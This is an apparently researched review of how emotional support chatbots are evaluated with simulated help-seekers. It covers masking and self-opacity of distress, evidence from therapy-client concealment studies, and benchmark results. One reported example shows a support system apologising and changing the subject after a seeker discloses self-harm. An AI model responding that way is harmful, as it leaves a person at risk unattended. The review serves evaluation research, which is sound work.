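# Simulated Help-Seekers That Cannot Hide Distress in Emotional Support Evaluation

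## Simulated help-seekers, felt distress and expressed distress

In an emotional support conversation, a person in distress (the seeker) talks about a problem, and someone else (the supporter) tries to ease the distress. Friends and relatives have always acted as supporters, and now chatbots do too. According to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), millions of people turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support.

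To test how well a chatbot gives emotional support, researchers often have a second language model play the help-seeker. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text, including a conversation.) This is cheap and fast, but the results depend on how closely the simulated seeker resembles a real one.

### ESConv and the task it set

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) defined the task in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. The seeker starts with a negative emotion, the intensity of that emotion on a scale such as 1 to 5, and an underlying problem. The supporter knows none of this at first and must learn it by talking to the seeker. The conversation counts as effective if the intensity is lower at the end.

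Liu and colleagues had in mind the help a friend or peer gives, not professional counselling. The psychologist Clara Hill had divided helping into exploration, insight and action. Liu's team kept the first and last stages but replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting another person's feelings is hard and risky for inexperienced supporters.

The ESConv dataset gives chatbots example conversations to learn from. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, played both the help-seekers and the supporters. Of 5,449 applicants for the supporter role, only 425 passed the training. Seekers mostly talked about problems they had at the time, and they rated the intensity of their emotion before and after the chat. In the 1,053 conversations kept, the average intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14.

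That fall is partly due to selection, because one criterion for keeping a conversation was an improvement of at least one point. In 130 cases, the conversation met the other criteria but did not show this improvement. The team concluded that most of these seekers had read the scale backwards, then corrected and kept 92% of the cases. They may well have been right, but a collection selected this way will still contain few people who were as unhappy after the conversation as before it.

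ESConv became the field's common reference. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of such systems, counted 330 citations by June 2025, and Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, still use it as their main sample of real human support. They had a language model label the emotion in each message of the released version's 1,300 conversations. By those labels, 95.2% of the conversations begin negative and 67.3% end positive. Liu and colleagues had asked the seekers how they felt, whereas Gong and colleagues measured the emotion in what the seekers typed. The two probably agree for most people in most chats, but problems arise when they differ.

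### Why researchers replaced human role-players

Liu and colleagues tested their chatbots by paying participants to chat with two models each and say which had supported them better. They collected 100 conversations for every pair of models. Testing a new model this way requires recruiting people again. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ESC-Eval*, instead gave the seeker's role to a language model trained partly on ESConv, citing the high cost and low efficiency of using people. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, add that human role-players work from predefined scenarios and so miss much of what happens in real conversations.

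Simulation removes most of the limit on how many conversations a study can include. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810, pairing each of 30 kinds of simulated user with each of 9 chatbots three times.

Apart from cost, there is also an ethical reason to simulate help-seekers. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy, research ethics and possible harm all restrict experiments on people with mental health difficulties. A developer should not have to test an early version of a chatbot on someone in despair to find out whether it handles despair badly. *DIAL* (2025), which trains simulated users on conversations with a mental health chatbot, similarly argues that simulation lets developers revise a system quickly without giving real users a poor experience.

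### How a test with a simulated seeker runs

The test begins with a profile, a description of the person to play. Heo and colleagues combine a summary of the seeker's main problem with nine features, including how much the seeker resists help, how much he reveals and how long his messages are. One example is a person under constant stress at work who is exhausted and sleeps badly. The profile goes to the simulator, a language model together with the prompts and control code that make it play the part. The supporter does not see the profile.

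The simulator and supporter then take turns responding to the conversation so far. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 20 turns. Its simulator can also end the chat early by writing a stop marker, either because the seeker has had enough support or because the supporter evidently cannot help.

Finally, a judge model, which is another language model given a written rubric, reads the conversation and rates the supporter on five-point scales for qualities such as empathy, engagement and improvement in the seeker's mood. Yang and colleagues repeat the procedure with 50 profiles for each chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues use the same procedure to look for harm. Their simulator is instructed to draw out unsafe replies, and the chat stops after 10 turns or once a clear failure occurs. The judge model then rates risks such as encouraging dependence on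 the chatbot.

In this basic loop, the supporter and the judge model receive only words from the seeker, so the judge model infers any improvement in the seeker's mood from sentences that the simulator wrote. The simplest simulators have no other record of mood to check, because they only turn a profile into sentences.

Other simulators generate an inner state, a set of variables the supporter never sees, before writing the seeker's reply. Li and colleagues built one that records which thoughts, emotions and behaviours are active at that moment, then writes the spoken reply in a separate field. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses more steps. Its simulator first selects an emotional reaction to the supporter's last message, such as feeling understood or feeling scared, with an intensity of low, moderate or high. It then chooses what the seeker will do, and finally the wording.

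### Four ways that words and feelings come apart

Felt distress is how bad the seeker feels. For a person, the closest measure is usually a private rating like the ones in ESConv. For a simulator, it is the value set by its inner state, which implies nothing about whether the program has feelings. A simulator without an inner state has no felt distress, so its words cannot misrepresent it. Expressed distress is how bad the seeker sounds from the words alone.

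It helps to put both on the 1-to-5 scale and write $F$ for felt and $E$ for expressed distress. The gap between them is

$$G = F - E.$$

When $G$ is zero, the seeker sounds exactly as bad as he feels. When it is positive, he feels worse than he sounds.

In an invented example, a seeker's partner moved out three weeks ago. He barely sleeps, and he cries in the car before work, so his felt distress is 4. A supporter asks how he has been.

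He might withhold, which means leaving the feeling out: "I really just wanted to ask how we get both names off the lease." Everything he says is true, but the supporter learns only about a practical problem, not about the nights.

Or he might minimise the feeling by mentioning it but making it sound milder than it is, as in "It's been a bit rough, but people go through worse." The supporter then knows he is distressed but underestimates how much.

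In feigned improvement, the seeker falsely says he feels better, as in "Thanks, that actually helped, I feel a lot better." He may say it to be polite or to get away. Feigned improvement does the most damage to a test, because the test is meant to measure a fall in distress. It tends to come late in a conversation, because the seeker must first have admitted to some distress.

These three are forms of masking. The seeker knows roughly how he feels and lets less of it show.

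In the remaining case, he doesn't know what is wrong. He says, "I'm not upset or anything, I'm just tired all the time, and my stomach's been off," which is an honest but incomplete account. This is self-opacity, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator around it in *Words Caught in the Heart*. They observe that therapy clients may feel distress before they can explain it coherently, and that a concern may first surface as a single incident or a tentative remark. Their simulator therefore tracks willingness to disclose separately from the ability to put an experience into words, so a simulated client can come to understand a problem and still hesitate to talk about it.

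Masking and self-opacity can look identical from the outside, since a short, vague answer fits both. They probably call for different kinds of help, though. A person who is hiding something needs a reason to trust the supporter, but trust alone will not make someone reveal a feeling he has not yet recognised and cannot name. He needs help finding words for it.

Help-seekers can also express more distress than they feel, which makes $G$ negative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation*, note that psychiatric patients sometimes conceal symptoms out of stigma and sometimes exaggerate them, for instance to support a disability claim. Exaggeration matters a great deal in diagnosis but less here, because it would make a supporter look worse than it is.

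Resistance is also different from masking. A seeker who answers "you're not listening, none of this helps" is rejecting the support, but he may be open about how he feels. A seeker who is masking distress can be very agreeable.

### Suppression and resolution

Supporter behaviour is called resolution if it lowers felt distress, and suppression if it lowers expressed distress without changing felt distress.

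Suppose the man with the lease is open about his distress at first, with felt and expressed distress both at 4. One supporter tells him how strong he is, lists reasons to be hopeful and changes the subject whenever he returns to the breakup, so he stops bringing it up. He ends with expressed distress at 2 and felt distress still at 4. Another supporter asks about the nights, stays on the subject and helps him arrange to see a friend at the weekend. He ends with both at 2. Someone who looks only at how distressed he sounds would see the same fall from 4 to 2 in both conversations.

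The definitions concern effects, not motives, so a warm and well-meaning supporter can still suppress distress. Masking isn't always a sign of suppression, because a seeker may already be masking when the conversation starts. Resolution can also make a seeker sound more distressed although he feels better. For example, a seeker who feels distress at level 4 but expresses only 2 may open up and finish the conversation both feeling and expressing 3.

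Psychologists use a similar term, "expressive suppression", in a different sense. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, defines it as "inhibiting ongoing emotion-expressive behavior". It is something people do to their own expression, close to masking, and it need not involve a supporter. In one of the experiments that Gross reviews, participants watched a short film of an arm amputation. Those told to hide their reactions showed less disgust than those who simply watched, but they felt just as much of it and showed more bodily signs of arousal. Similarly, *Psychological Resilience*, a review of research on emotion regulation, cites a meta-analysis in which expressive suppression had a large effect on behaviour and no consistent effect on negative feeling.

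The finding is not settled. *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024) reports two studies that tested each participant under different instructions, and in both, hiding an emotion reduced negative feeling. There is good evidence that people can look calmer than they feel, but hiding a feeling may also weaken it somewhat. Anyone building a seeker that masks distress therefore has to decide whether felt distress should stay fixed or fall slightly while the seeker hides it. Evidence from laboratory films also may not carry over to typing to a chatbot about a breakup.

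### Two complaints about simulated seekers

Researchers make two complaints about simulated seekers, and it is easy to run them together.

One complaint is that simulated seekers are comforted too easily, with their distress falling sooner and for less reason than a person's would. Yang and colleagues describe seekers who respond constructively, accept a new way of looking at the problem and become reassured within a few turns. Sabour and colleagues likewise find that simulated therapy clients resolve their core issues within a single session.

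The other complaint is that simulated seekers never mask their distress. Zhang and colleagues make the point a little more cautiously, writing that researchers usually model simulated patients as cooperative, truthful and equally honest on every topic. This complaint is about the gap $G$, which stays at zero because the seeker's words match its distress, however fast or slowly that distress falls.

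Part of the confusion comes from the word "cooperative", which can describe a simulated seeker that is too easily comforted or one that hides nothing. Yang and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues also object that simulated seekers disclose too readily, which is a form of the second fault. A simulator can have either fault without the other. A seeker whose distress takes twenty turns to shift, and who reports it accurately at every turn, is hard to comfort but hides nothing. Another might conceal everything for three turns and then truly recover at the first kind word.

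## How people hide distress from therapists and chatbots

Simulated seekers never hide their distress, which matters more the more often real people do. Most of the evidence on real people comes from psychotherapy, where clients should be more willing to be open because they came for help and therapists have a duty of confidentiality.

### A survey of 547 therapy clients

In *Lying in psychotherapy*, Blanchard and Farber (2015) asked 547 adult clients what they had been dishonest about with their therapists. Ninety-three per cent reported at least one lie, and 72.6% reported lying about the therapy itself.

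*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) describes how respondents reported dishonesty in therapy. From a list of 58 topics, they ticked any on which they remembered being dishonest and rated each from 1 ("a tiny bit") to 5 ("totally or extremely"). They could also tick that they had never been dishonest. The researchers designed the list to include secrets, hidden reactions and things left unsaid, so a "lie" here could mean withholding or minimising as well as an outright falsehood.

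Clients lied most often about their distress. According to Refinery29's summary of the book that Blanchard and Farber later wrote with Melanie Love, 54% had lied about how bad they felt and 39% about how severe their symptoms were. According to Blanchard, 31% had lied about suicidal thoughts and 10% about past suicide attempts. Clients also commonly pretended to find the therapy effective and to like the therapist's comments.

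Respondents then chose one lie to describe in detail and picked their motives from a list of 28. For the 106 lies about therapy or the therapist, the most common motives were politeness and not wanting to upset the therapist, which applied to 42%. For the 325 lies about other topics, the most common were discomfort and embarrassment. So people hide their opinion of the help for different reasons than they hide their problems. This matters when testing chatbots because a seeker who says "thanks, that helped" is both reporting his mood and judging the supporter.

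### From 93% of clients to a single conversation

The researchers recruited participants through Craigslist, a classified advertising website, and entered them all in a draw for gift cards. They advertised a "survey on psychotherapy" without mentioning lies, which probably kept out some people with a particular interest in lying. Still, the respondents selected themselves, and another 150 people started the survey without finishing it. Across this survey and a later version, about three quarters of respondents were women, and the sample was younger and better educated than American therapy clients in general.

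A survey like this can show that clients hide distress, and it gives a fair idea of which topics they hide most and the reasons they give. It is much weaker evidence of what share of all clients hide distress. It also depends on clients' memory, and on their being more honest with researchers than they were with their therapists.

For anyone building a simulator, there is a more basic difficulty. The 93% is the share of clients who had *ever* lied to a therapist, whereas a simulator needs a rate per conversation. Across both versions of the survey, the median respondent had seen the current therapist 28 times. Suppose that a client hides something in only one session out of ten, independently each time. The chance of at least one lie in 28 sessions is then

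$$1 - 0.9^{28} \approx 0.95.$$

A figure like 93% could therefore come from clients who are candid nine times out of ten or from clients who hide the same thing every week.

*Secrets in Psychotherapy*, a study supervised by the psychologist Clara Hill, points towards the lower rate. It followed 39 pairs of clients and trainee therapists and collected reports after every session. Clients concealed secrets fairly rarely, and less often than they disclosed them. But clients can play down a bad week without keeping a secret, so the study may miss much of the minimising that Blanchard and Farber's respondents reported.

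The rate also depends on which people are counted. Blanchard and Farber's 31% is a share of all clients, including those who had never had a suicidal thought. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* used two larger online samples, of 2,011 and 2,499 people, and counted only those who had experienced the problem. In both samples, about 37% of the people who had been suicidal had withheld it from a clinician. For depression, the figures were 38% and 29%. These rates are more useful for a simulator because its profile already specifies that the seeker is depressed or suicidal, but they too cover a person's whole history with clinicians rather than one conversation.

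### Fear, politeness and feigned improvement

People who hide suicidal thoughts often fear what will happen if they admit to them. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) analysed short essays by 66 therapy clients who had concealed such thoughts. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly being sent to hospital against their will, and believed that disclosing even mild suicidal thoughts could lead to this. Shame was a secondary motive. Blanchard found much the same among 107 clients, but the two samples probably overlap, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

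Blanchard also retells a case of this fear from the clinical literature. A young woman told her therapist that she would no longer discuss her suicidal thoughts, and the therapist replied that she would then have to go to hospital. Over the following weeks she seemed more cheerful, and the therapist concluded that the crisis was over. The patient died by suicide soon afterwards, leaving a recording in which she said that the threat had destroyed her trust. A judge model that read only those last sessions might well have credited the therapist with improving her mood.

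People who conceal things from clinicians may also conceal them from researchers in surveys and interviews. Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, therefore studied what people post unprompted. They analysed 98 of the most-viewed English-language TikTok videos for four search terms, such as "lying to my therapist". In 90 of them, the creators gave a reason for hiding symptoms. In 31 they treated disclosure as leading to punishment, usually hospitalisation, and in 28 they hid symptoms to manage other people's feelings or impressions.

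In nine videos, the creators said they had falsely told their therapists they were doing better, which often led to fewer sessions or an early end to treatment. One captioned her video "was hoping you would see right through me". Others were pleased to have fooled the therapist, and some felt guilty about it.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each motive is. The search terms selected for people who lie to clinicians, TikTok's ranking selected for entertaining videos, and the creators were performing for an audience. But the videos are evidence that people feign improvement without a researcher asking about it, and that doing so can end the help they receive. The equivalent in a chatbot test is a seeker who says he feels better and leaves. Yang and colleagues' simulator can end a conversation because the seeker has had enough support, but a real person may use the same words because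 he is tired of the supporter.

Some reassuring answers are sincere but misleading. Blanchard cites the clinician Mays's argument that a session can leave a suicidal client feeling heard, less anxious and more hopeful, so he honestly reports feeling better. After leaving, he may become distressed again when he realises that nothing in his life has changed. Because his distress really did fall during the session, looking for masking would not reveal the problem, and only a later measurement would.

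### Hiding more as things get worse

Interviews with patients suggest that the gap between felt and expressed distress varies. Giving a simulated seeker a fixed gap, so that he always sounds, say, one point better than he feels, would be a simple way to model masking, but it would miss this variation.

For *Deterioration in mental health* (2026), Låver, McAleavey and colleagues interviewed 15 outpatients in western Norway about what getting worse is like. Many said they hid or played down their distress precisely when they were deteriorating. Some wanted to spare their families worry or to avoid questions and fuss, and for some it was a habit from childhood. The researchers came to regard concealment as part of deterioration, and suggested it may be both a symptom and a risk factor.

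If that is right, expressed distress can stay the same while felt distress rises. A person who feels distress at level 2 and sounds like a 2 may feel a 4 a month later and still sound like a 2, so $G$ grows with $F$. A sample of fifteen people is too small to show how common this pattern is or how steep the relationship is. But the possibility is serious for simulators, because the seekers who most need help would be the ones who express the least of what they feel.

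Concealment also affects private ratings, which are the best available measure of felt distress. One of Låver's patients said early in her interview that her questionnaire scores showed improvement. She later admitted that she skipped the questionnaire when she felt particularly bad, because she feared what her answers might disclose. Her scores therefore came mainly from her better weeks.

Other patients were partly hiding their distress from themselves. One trusted her therapist and had never meant to deceive anyone, but had tried to convince herself that things were better than they were. A few had ignored their symptoms for so long that they lost touch with how they were doing, and ended up in hospital with serious physical illness. Two of the TikTok creators in Roske and colleagues' sample said that they told their therapists nothing because they did not know what they felt.

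Alexithymia is the clinical term for a lasting difficulty in recognising one's own emotions or putting them into words. Blanchard describes an Israeli study of 35 people who had made medically serious suicide attempts, 67 who had made less serious ones and 71 who had made none. Mental pain distinguished both groups of attempters from those who had made no attempt. Poor self-disclosure, alexithymia and loneliness were the main factors that distinguished the serious attempts from the less serious ones. The study cannot show which came first, but it is a reason to take self-opacity seriously.

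Laboratory experiments on expressive suppression have produced conflicting results on whether hiding an emotion weakens it, and they cover only brief hiding under instruction. Hiding an emotion for months may have a different effect. Blanchard reports interviews with 52 Irish men who had attempted suicide, two thirds of whom had never told anyone about their feelings. The interviewer concluded that the constant effort of looking strong had made their distress worse. A simulator could reasonably let felt distress fall slightly when a seeker hides it during one conversation, but over a series of conversations, hiding it might make it rise.

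### Are people more candid with a machine?

Several of these motives ought to weaken when the listener is a chatbot, because it cannot commit anyone to hospital and people need not worry about upsetting it. Roske and colleagues wondered why people tell millions of strangers what they will not tell a therapist, and suggest that it may be easier to confide in people who cannot hospitalise them.

How much distress people disclose may depend on how they are asked and whether they think their answers are private. Roske's team cite earlier findings that people report more mental health symptoms in anonymous surveys. Blanchard cites a study of US National Guard soldiers in which the perceived confidentiality of an assessment changed the rate of disclosure by 57%. One of Låver and colleagues' patients found it easier to be honest on a questionnaire because he habitually hid his symptoms when talking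 to people.

But some people disclose suicidal thoughts to a clinician after denying them on a form. Blanchard reports that 13.8% of 355 clients at a college counselling centre denied suicidal thoughts on the intake questionnaire and then admitted them to a counsellor during a full assessment. Clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* describe military clients who deny such thoughts on screening forms and bring them up several sessions later, once they feel safe. A form can't earn a client's trust or reply helpfully, and Baumann and Hill (2016), in *Client Concealment and Disclosure of Secrets in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, found that clients who had told a secret did so because they trusted the therapist and expected to benefit.

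All these comparisons compare a form with a person, and a chatbot falls somewhere between the two. It answers, often warmly, which might earn some trust. It may also keep a record, which gives users a reason to hold back if they fear someone will read it. I think this indirect evidence suggests that removing the human listener removes some motives for hiding distress and some for disclosing it, with no clear net effect. A simulator that assumes people are fully open with chatbots would go well beyond this evidence.

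### The private thoughts behind chatbot messages

People leave a good deal unsaid to chatbots even when they have little to fear. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. Each person did two tasks of their choice with one of 20 language models, with up to ten minutes for each. While chatting, participants wrote notes that the chatbot never saw, recording why they were sending a message and how they reacted to each reply. The study collected 10,174 of these notes across 2,155 conversations.

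In one example, similar to that of the man who asks about his lease, a participant asks for help preparing for a trip in words any traveller might use. The private note shows that the participant is anxious and has little experience of travelling abroad.

Jin and colleagues had a judge model score how much of each thought people expressed in the conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it). On average, messages scored 3.22 for conveying the person's reason for sending them, but only 2.00 for conveying the person's reaction to the chatbot's previous reply.

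Most private reactions (72.2%) were positive. Among the rest, the team found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in participants' thoughts, compared with 450 in their messages from the same conversations. Participants mostly kept building on the task whatever their reaction, so a user who keeps talking may not be satisfied.

The team then asked three of the strongest models available in early 2026 to infer the thoughts from the conversation. A judge model again scored the guesses from 1 to 5 for similarity to what the person had written.

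| Model | Reason for a message | Reaction to a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

The models did worse on reactions even though they were also given the user's next message when there was one. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty is in the task itself, since several reactions can fit the same words. A judge model that infers a seeker's mood from a transcript has the same problem.

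The models predicted a user's next message better when they had the user's private notes on their thoughts, with the average similarity score rising from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. This supports the idea of giving a simulator an inner state, though a score of 30.6 also means the thoughts did not determine most of the wording.

These were everyday tasks on subjects such as travel, food, business and health, not emotional crises. The hidden reactions were mostly about whether an answer was relevant or well presented, and people may have left them out to save effort. Someone in despair has stronger reasons to hide but may also have come specifically to talk about their feelings, so the gap could be larger or smaller. Jin and colleagues add that writing down thoughts may sharpen them, and that participants could record only thoughts they were aware of. The method would therefore miss self-opacity.

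### What a faithful simulator would need

A simulated seeker modelled on these people would need triggers for hiding distress. Some would depend on the supporter, such as mentioning hospital or seeming unable to cope. In one of the videos that Roske and colleagues analysed, a therapist cried at the creator's story, and the creator felt guilty and stopped talking. Other triggers come from the seeker's circumstances, such as a mother in the room, or from the subject itself. Farber told TIME that some clients avoid talking about a trauma because they expect the memory to overwhelm them.

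A simulated seeker would also have to be more open about some topics than others. The military clients mentioned above discussed everything that was bothering them except suicide. Neither a single honesty setting for the whole profile nor a generally reserved manner can produce that pattern. The seeker should be able to talk at length and with feeling about his breakup while leaving out the worst of it.

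There is less evidence on how hidden distress shows. Blanchard quotes advice from Shea, who wrote a handbook on assessing suicide risk, to listen for the slightest hesitation when a client answers a question about suicide. In one TikTok video, the creator's pencil wavers between "not at all" and "very often" before she marks "not at all" for every symptom. In a typed chat, the supporter would see only the final answers. Their uniformity may be a clue, as a missing questionnaire was with Låver's patient, but there may also be no clue at all. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical paper on suicide care, argues that patients can hide suicidal intent while completing their safety plan and appearing fully cooperative. A simulator that always gave a clue would make masking too easy to detect.

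Finally, the seeker needs conditions for opening up, which should depend on what he is hiding. In Baumann and Hill's study, where clients were mostly keeping secrets about sex and relationships, 63.9% said more direct questions would help, and only 6.6% said nothing would. Among the clients hiding suicidal thoughts in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, nearly half would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced. Shea also describes people who disclose in stages. They share a little, watch how the clinician responds, and then either go on or stop.

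Disclosure can take a long time. The clinicians who work with military clients describe three, four or five sessions before the subject comes up, while a typical chatbot test is one conversation of perhaps 20 turns. Even with a very good supporter, then, some realistic simulated seekers should still be hiding what matters most when the test ends.

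## How openly simulated seekers talk and how easily they are comforted

The two complaints about simulated seekers are that most of them hide nothing and that a good chatbot comforts them within a few turns. Researchers have measured both tendencies, but have measured ease of comfort better than openness.

### Asking a simulator for a guarded seeker

Researchers can test openness by asking a simulator for a seeker who reveals little and checking whether it produces one. Heo and colleagues did this using 11,066 conversations from Reddit forums such as r/offmychest, where one person posts about a problem and another replies. They kept the hostility and one-line answers that other datasets often filter out.

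Six of the nine features in the seekers' profiles are psychological: main way of coping, style of speech, resistance, engagement, self-disclosure, and the mix of positive, neutral and negative reactions to the supporter. The other three are message length, conversation length and whether the seeker swears. A language model labelled the psychological features, choosing among four levels for self-disclosure. In an invented example, a seeker at level 1 might write "I'm moving flat next month", and one at level 4 might write "I'm just someone people leave."

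Heo and colleagues then gave each simulator a set of profiles with these features, had it talk to GPT-5-mini, which played the supporter, and used the same model to label the new conversations. A good simulator should produce conversations whose labels match the profiles it was given.

They scored the match with macro F1, which takes each level of a feature separately. For high resistance, precision $P$ is the share of conversations labelled "high" whose profile asked for high resistance. Recall $R$ is the share of profiles asking for high resistance that produced it. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average over the $K$ levels:

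$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}.$$

A rare level therefore counts as much as a common one. Suppose that of 100 profiles, 70 specify low resistance, 20 medium and 10 high, and that a simulator gives every seeker low resistance. It is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for low resistance and zero for the other two levels, so its macro F1 is 0.27. Picking a level at random would score about 0.29.

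| Simulator | Resistance | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| The same Llama model, trained on the Reddit conversations | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Heo and colleagues' full simulator | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Most models without special training did little better on these two features than the lazy simulator in the example. Newer models may follow a profile more closely, and DeepSeek-V3.2 already matched the Reddit-trained Llama on resistance. The full simulator is the only one that scored above 0.4 on both features, a clear improvement, but it still gives many seekers the wrong level. The labels are also imperfect, since people who labelled self-disclosure in a sample of conversations agreed only 56% of the time.

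A low score shows that a simulator missed the requested level, but not that its seekers were too open or agreeable, since a simulator that made everyone hostile would also score badly. To see whether seekers leaned positive or negative, we can use another of Heo and colleagues' measurements. They ran the seekers' messages through VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) based on the emotional charge of its words. Seekers from ClientCAST and ESC-Judge, two simulators that rely on prompts alone, averaged 0.96 and 0.92. Those from ESC-Role, which Zhao and colleagues trained partly on ESConv, averaged 0.89. Even Eeyore, which its developers built to imitate people with depression, averaged 0.61. Heo and colleagues' own simulator averaged −0.06.

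The prompted simulators' averages are clearly too cheerful for people who are supposed to be in distress. VADER does make wordy, courteous seekers look happier than they are meant to be, because it counts polite words such as "thanks" and "helpful" as positive and tends to give long texts more extreme scores. It is also hard to say how negative a seeker should sound without the same score for the real Reddit posters.

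### A simulator trained on Reddit

Heo and colleagues built their simulator in two stages. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to predict what the Reddit seeker wrote next, and then froze it. In a long conversation this model tended to lose track of the features in its prompt. So they converted the features into a list of 14 numbers and fed it to a small separate network, the router, which outputs four weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$ that add up to 1. Each weight sets the strength of one "expert", a set of small adjustments to the frozen model. In each layer that has experts, the output for an input $x$ is

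$$y = Wx + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, \Delta_i(x),$$

where $W$ is the frozen part and $\Delta_i$ is the adjustment from expert $i$. This design is called a mixture of experts. An extra term in the training pushes the router to give different mixtures to seekers with different labels. Nobody assigned roles to the experts, but one came to dominate for open, cooperative seekers and another for seekers who avoid the subject and disclose little.

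Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the new simulator with three older ones, ESC-Judge, ESC-Role and Eeyore, using pairs of conversations that began from the same problem. They preferred the new simulator in 62% to 71% of comparisons, and the older one in at most 16%, when judging whether emotions shifted gradually instead of resolving abruptly. All three students agreed in only 27% of cases, so the preference is real but not very firm.

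The router computes its mixture once per conversation, so this control stays the same even as the supporter earns trust. The simulator also keeps no inner state, so its "guarded" seekers have no felt distress to hide.

The training data may also contain little masking. Heo and colleagues' labelling instructions included a style called "pleasing", for seekers who agree excessively with the supporter or play down their problems. This style and some others hardly occurred in the Reddit conversations, so the team dropped them from the simulator and kept "plain", "upset" and "verbose". People who post on a forum for getting things off their chest may seldom play down their problems, or may do so in ways that readers cannot detect from the text. Either way, a simulator trained on these conversations will rarely play problems down.

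Heo and colleagues also applied their labels to transcripts of spoken counselling, and they suggest testing chatbots for clinical settings on seekers at the two lower levels of self-disclosure. A seeker modelled on Reddit may therefore still be too open to represent a therapy client.

### What less agreeable seekers do to the scores

Heo and colleagues tested seven supporters, and a judge model rated all of them lower with the new simulator than with ESC-Judge's more cooperative seekers. The table shows the ratings, out of 5, for four of the supporters.

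| Supporter | Comforting, ESC-Judge | Comforting, Heo | Suggestions, ESC-Judge | Suggestions, Heo | Overall, ESC-Judge | Overall, Heo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.98 | 4.48 | 4.07 | 2.82 | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.91 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 5.00 | 4.84 |
| Llama trained on ESConv | 4.27 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 2.30 | 4.83 | 3.89 |
| Llama trained on PsyInsight | 4.32 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 1.98 | 4.92 | 4.07 |

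With ESC-Judge's seekers, all seven supporters scored at least 4.8 overall, so the scores barely distinguished them. The harder seekers produced a wider range of scores and changed the supporters' rankings on some skills. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell from first to fifth for its suggestions. In the worst conversations, supporters kept apologising to seekers who resisted and kept questioning seekers who barely answered.

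A judge model might mark a supporter down simply because the seeker is unpleasant. To check this, Heo and colleagues had two graduate students in clinical psychology rate 60 of the conversations. The students' ratings fell even more than the judge model's for comforting (0.90 points against 0.83) and suggestions (1.58 against 1.07), so a quirk of the judge model is unlikely to explain the drops.

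The supporters may have performed worse, or they may just have had less to work with. Some of the Reddit profiles call for a conversation of only four or five turns, which leaves little time for advice. Holding back suggestions can also be the right response to someone who has said almost nothing.

### Counsellors playing difficult seekers

Yang and colleagues first asked eight psychological counsellors to play the kind of difficult clients they knew from their work, in conversations with Chinese support systems. Each counsellor talked to three of eight systems without knowing which they were, rated them, and gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

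From the conversations and interviews, the researchers drew six kinds of behaviour that make a seeker hard to help:

- signs of high risk
- low engagement, with minimal or vague replies
- resistance to support
- limited self-disclosure
- unstable or intense emotions
- rigid, absolute or extremely negative thinking

Limited self-disclosure covers withholding, but none of the six covers pretending to improve. That may be because the counsellors had to think of challenging clients, and a client who pretends to improve can seem easy to work with.

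The counsellors did hide things in their role-play. In one published example, the counsellor plays a depressed student who at first cannot say what is wrong, then mentions self-harm late in the conversation when the supporter asks what the student does to feel a little better. The supporter apologises for any discomfort the question may have caused and asks about other ways to relax. In the interviews, counsellors complained that systems often mistook indirect signs of danger for ordinary sadness or a casual goodbye.

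### A seeker whose mood must get worse

Yang and colleagues then built a simulator of such seekers with DeepSeek-V3.2. Prompts set how engaged, resistant, terse and open the seeker is. At each turn, a separate emotion controller picks the seeker's emotion from a fixed list, gives a reason for any change and describes what the seeker is thinking. The simulator then writes the seeker's reply. For comparison, they gave an "average-case" seeker only the profile and the situation.

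The researchers tested 17 systems on 50 profiles they had picked as challenging. With average-case seekers, GPT-5.4 scored 4.88 out of 5 for improving the seeker's mood. With worst-case seekers, it scored 1.52, a fall of 68.9%, and no system scored above 1.54. On the judge model's scale, 2 means that the seeker's negative mood has not eased, and 1 means that the supporter has caused or worsened negative feelings.

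The average-case results are the best direct evidence that simulated seekers are too easily comforted. Claude-4.6-Sonnet averaged 4.98 over 50 conversations, which means 49 perfect scores and one 4. It would be remarkable if 49 out of 50 people with difficult problems were clearly happier after one chat. But a poor chatbot still fails with these seekers. PsyChat, an older specialised system, scored only 1.10.

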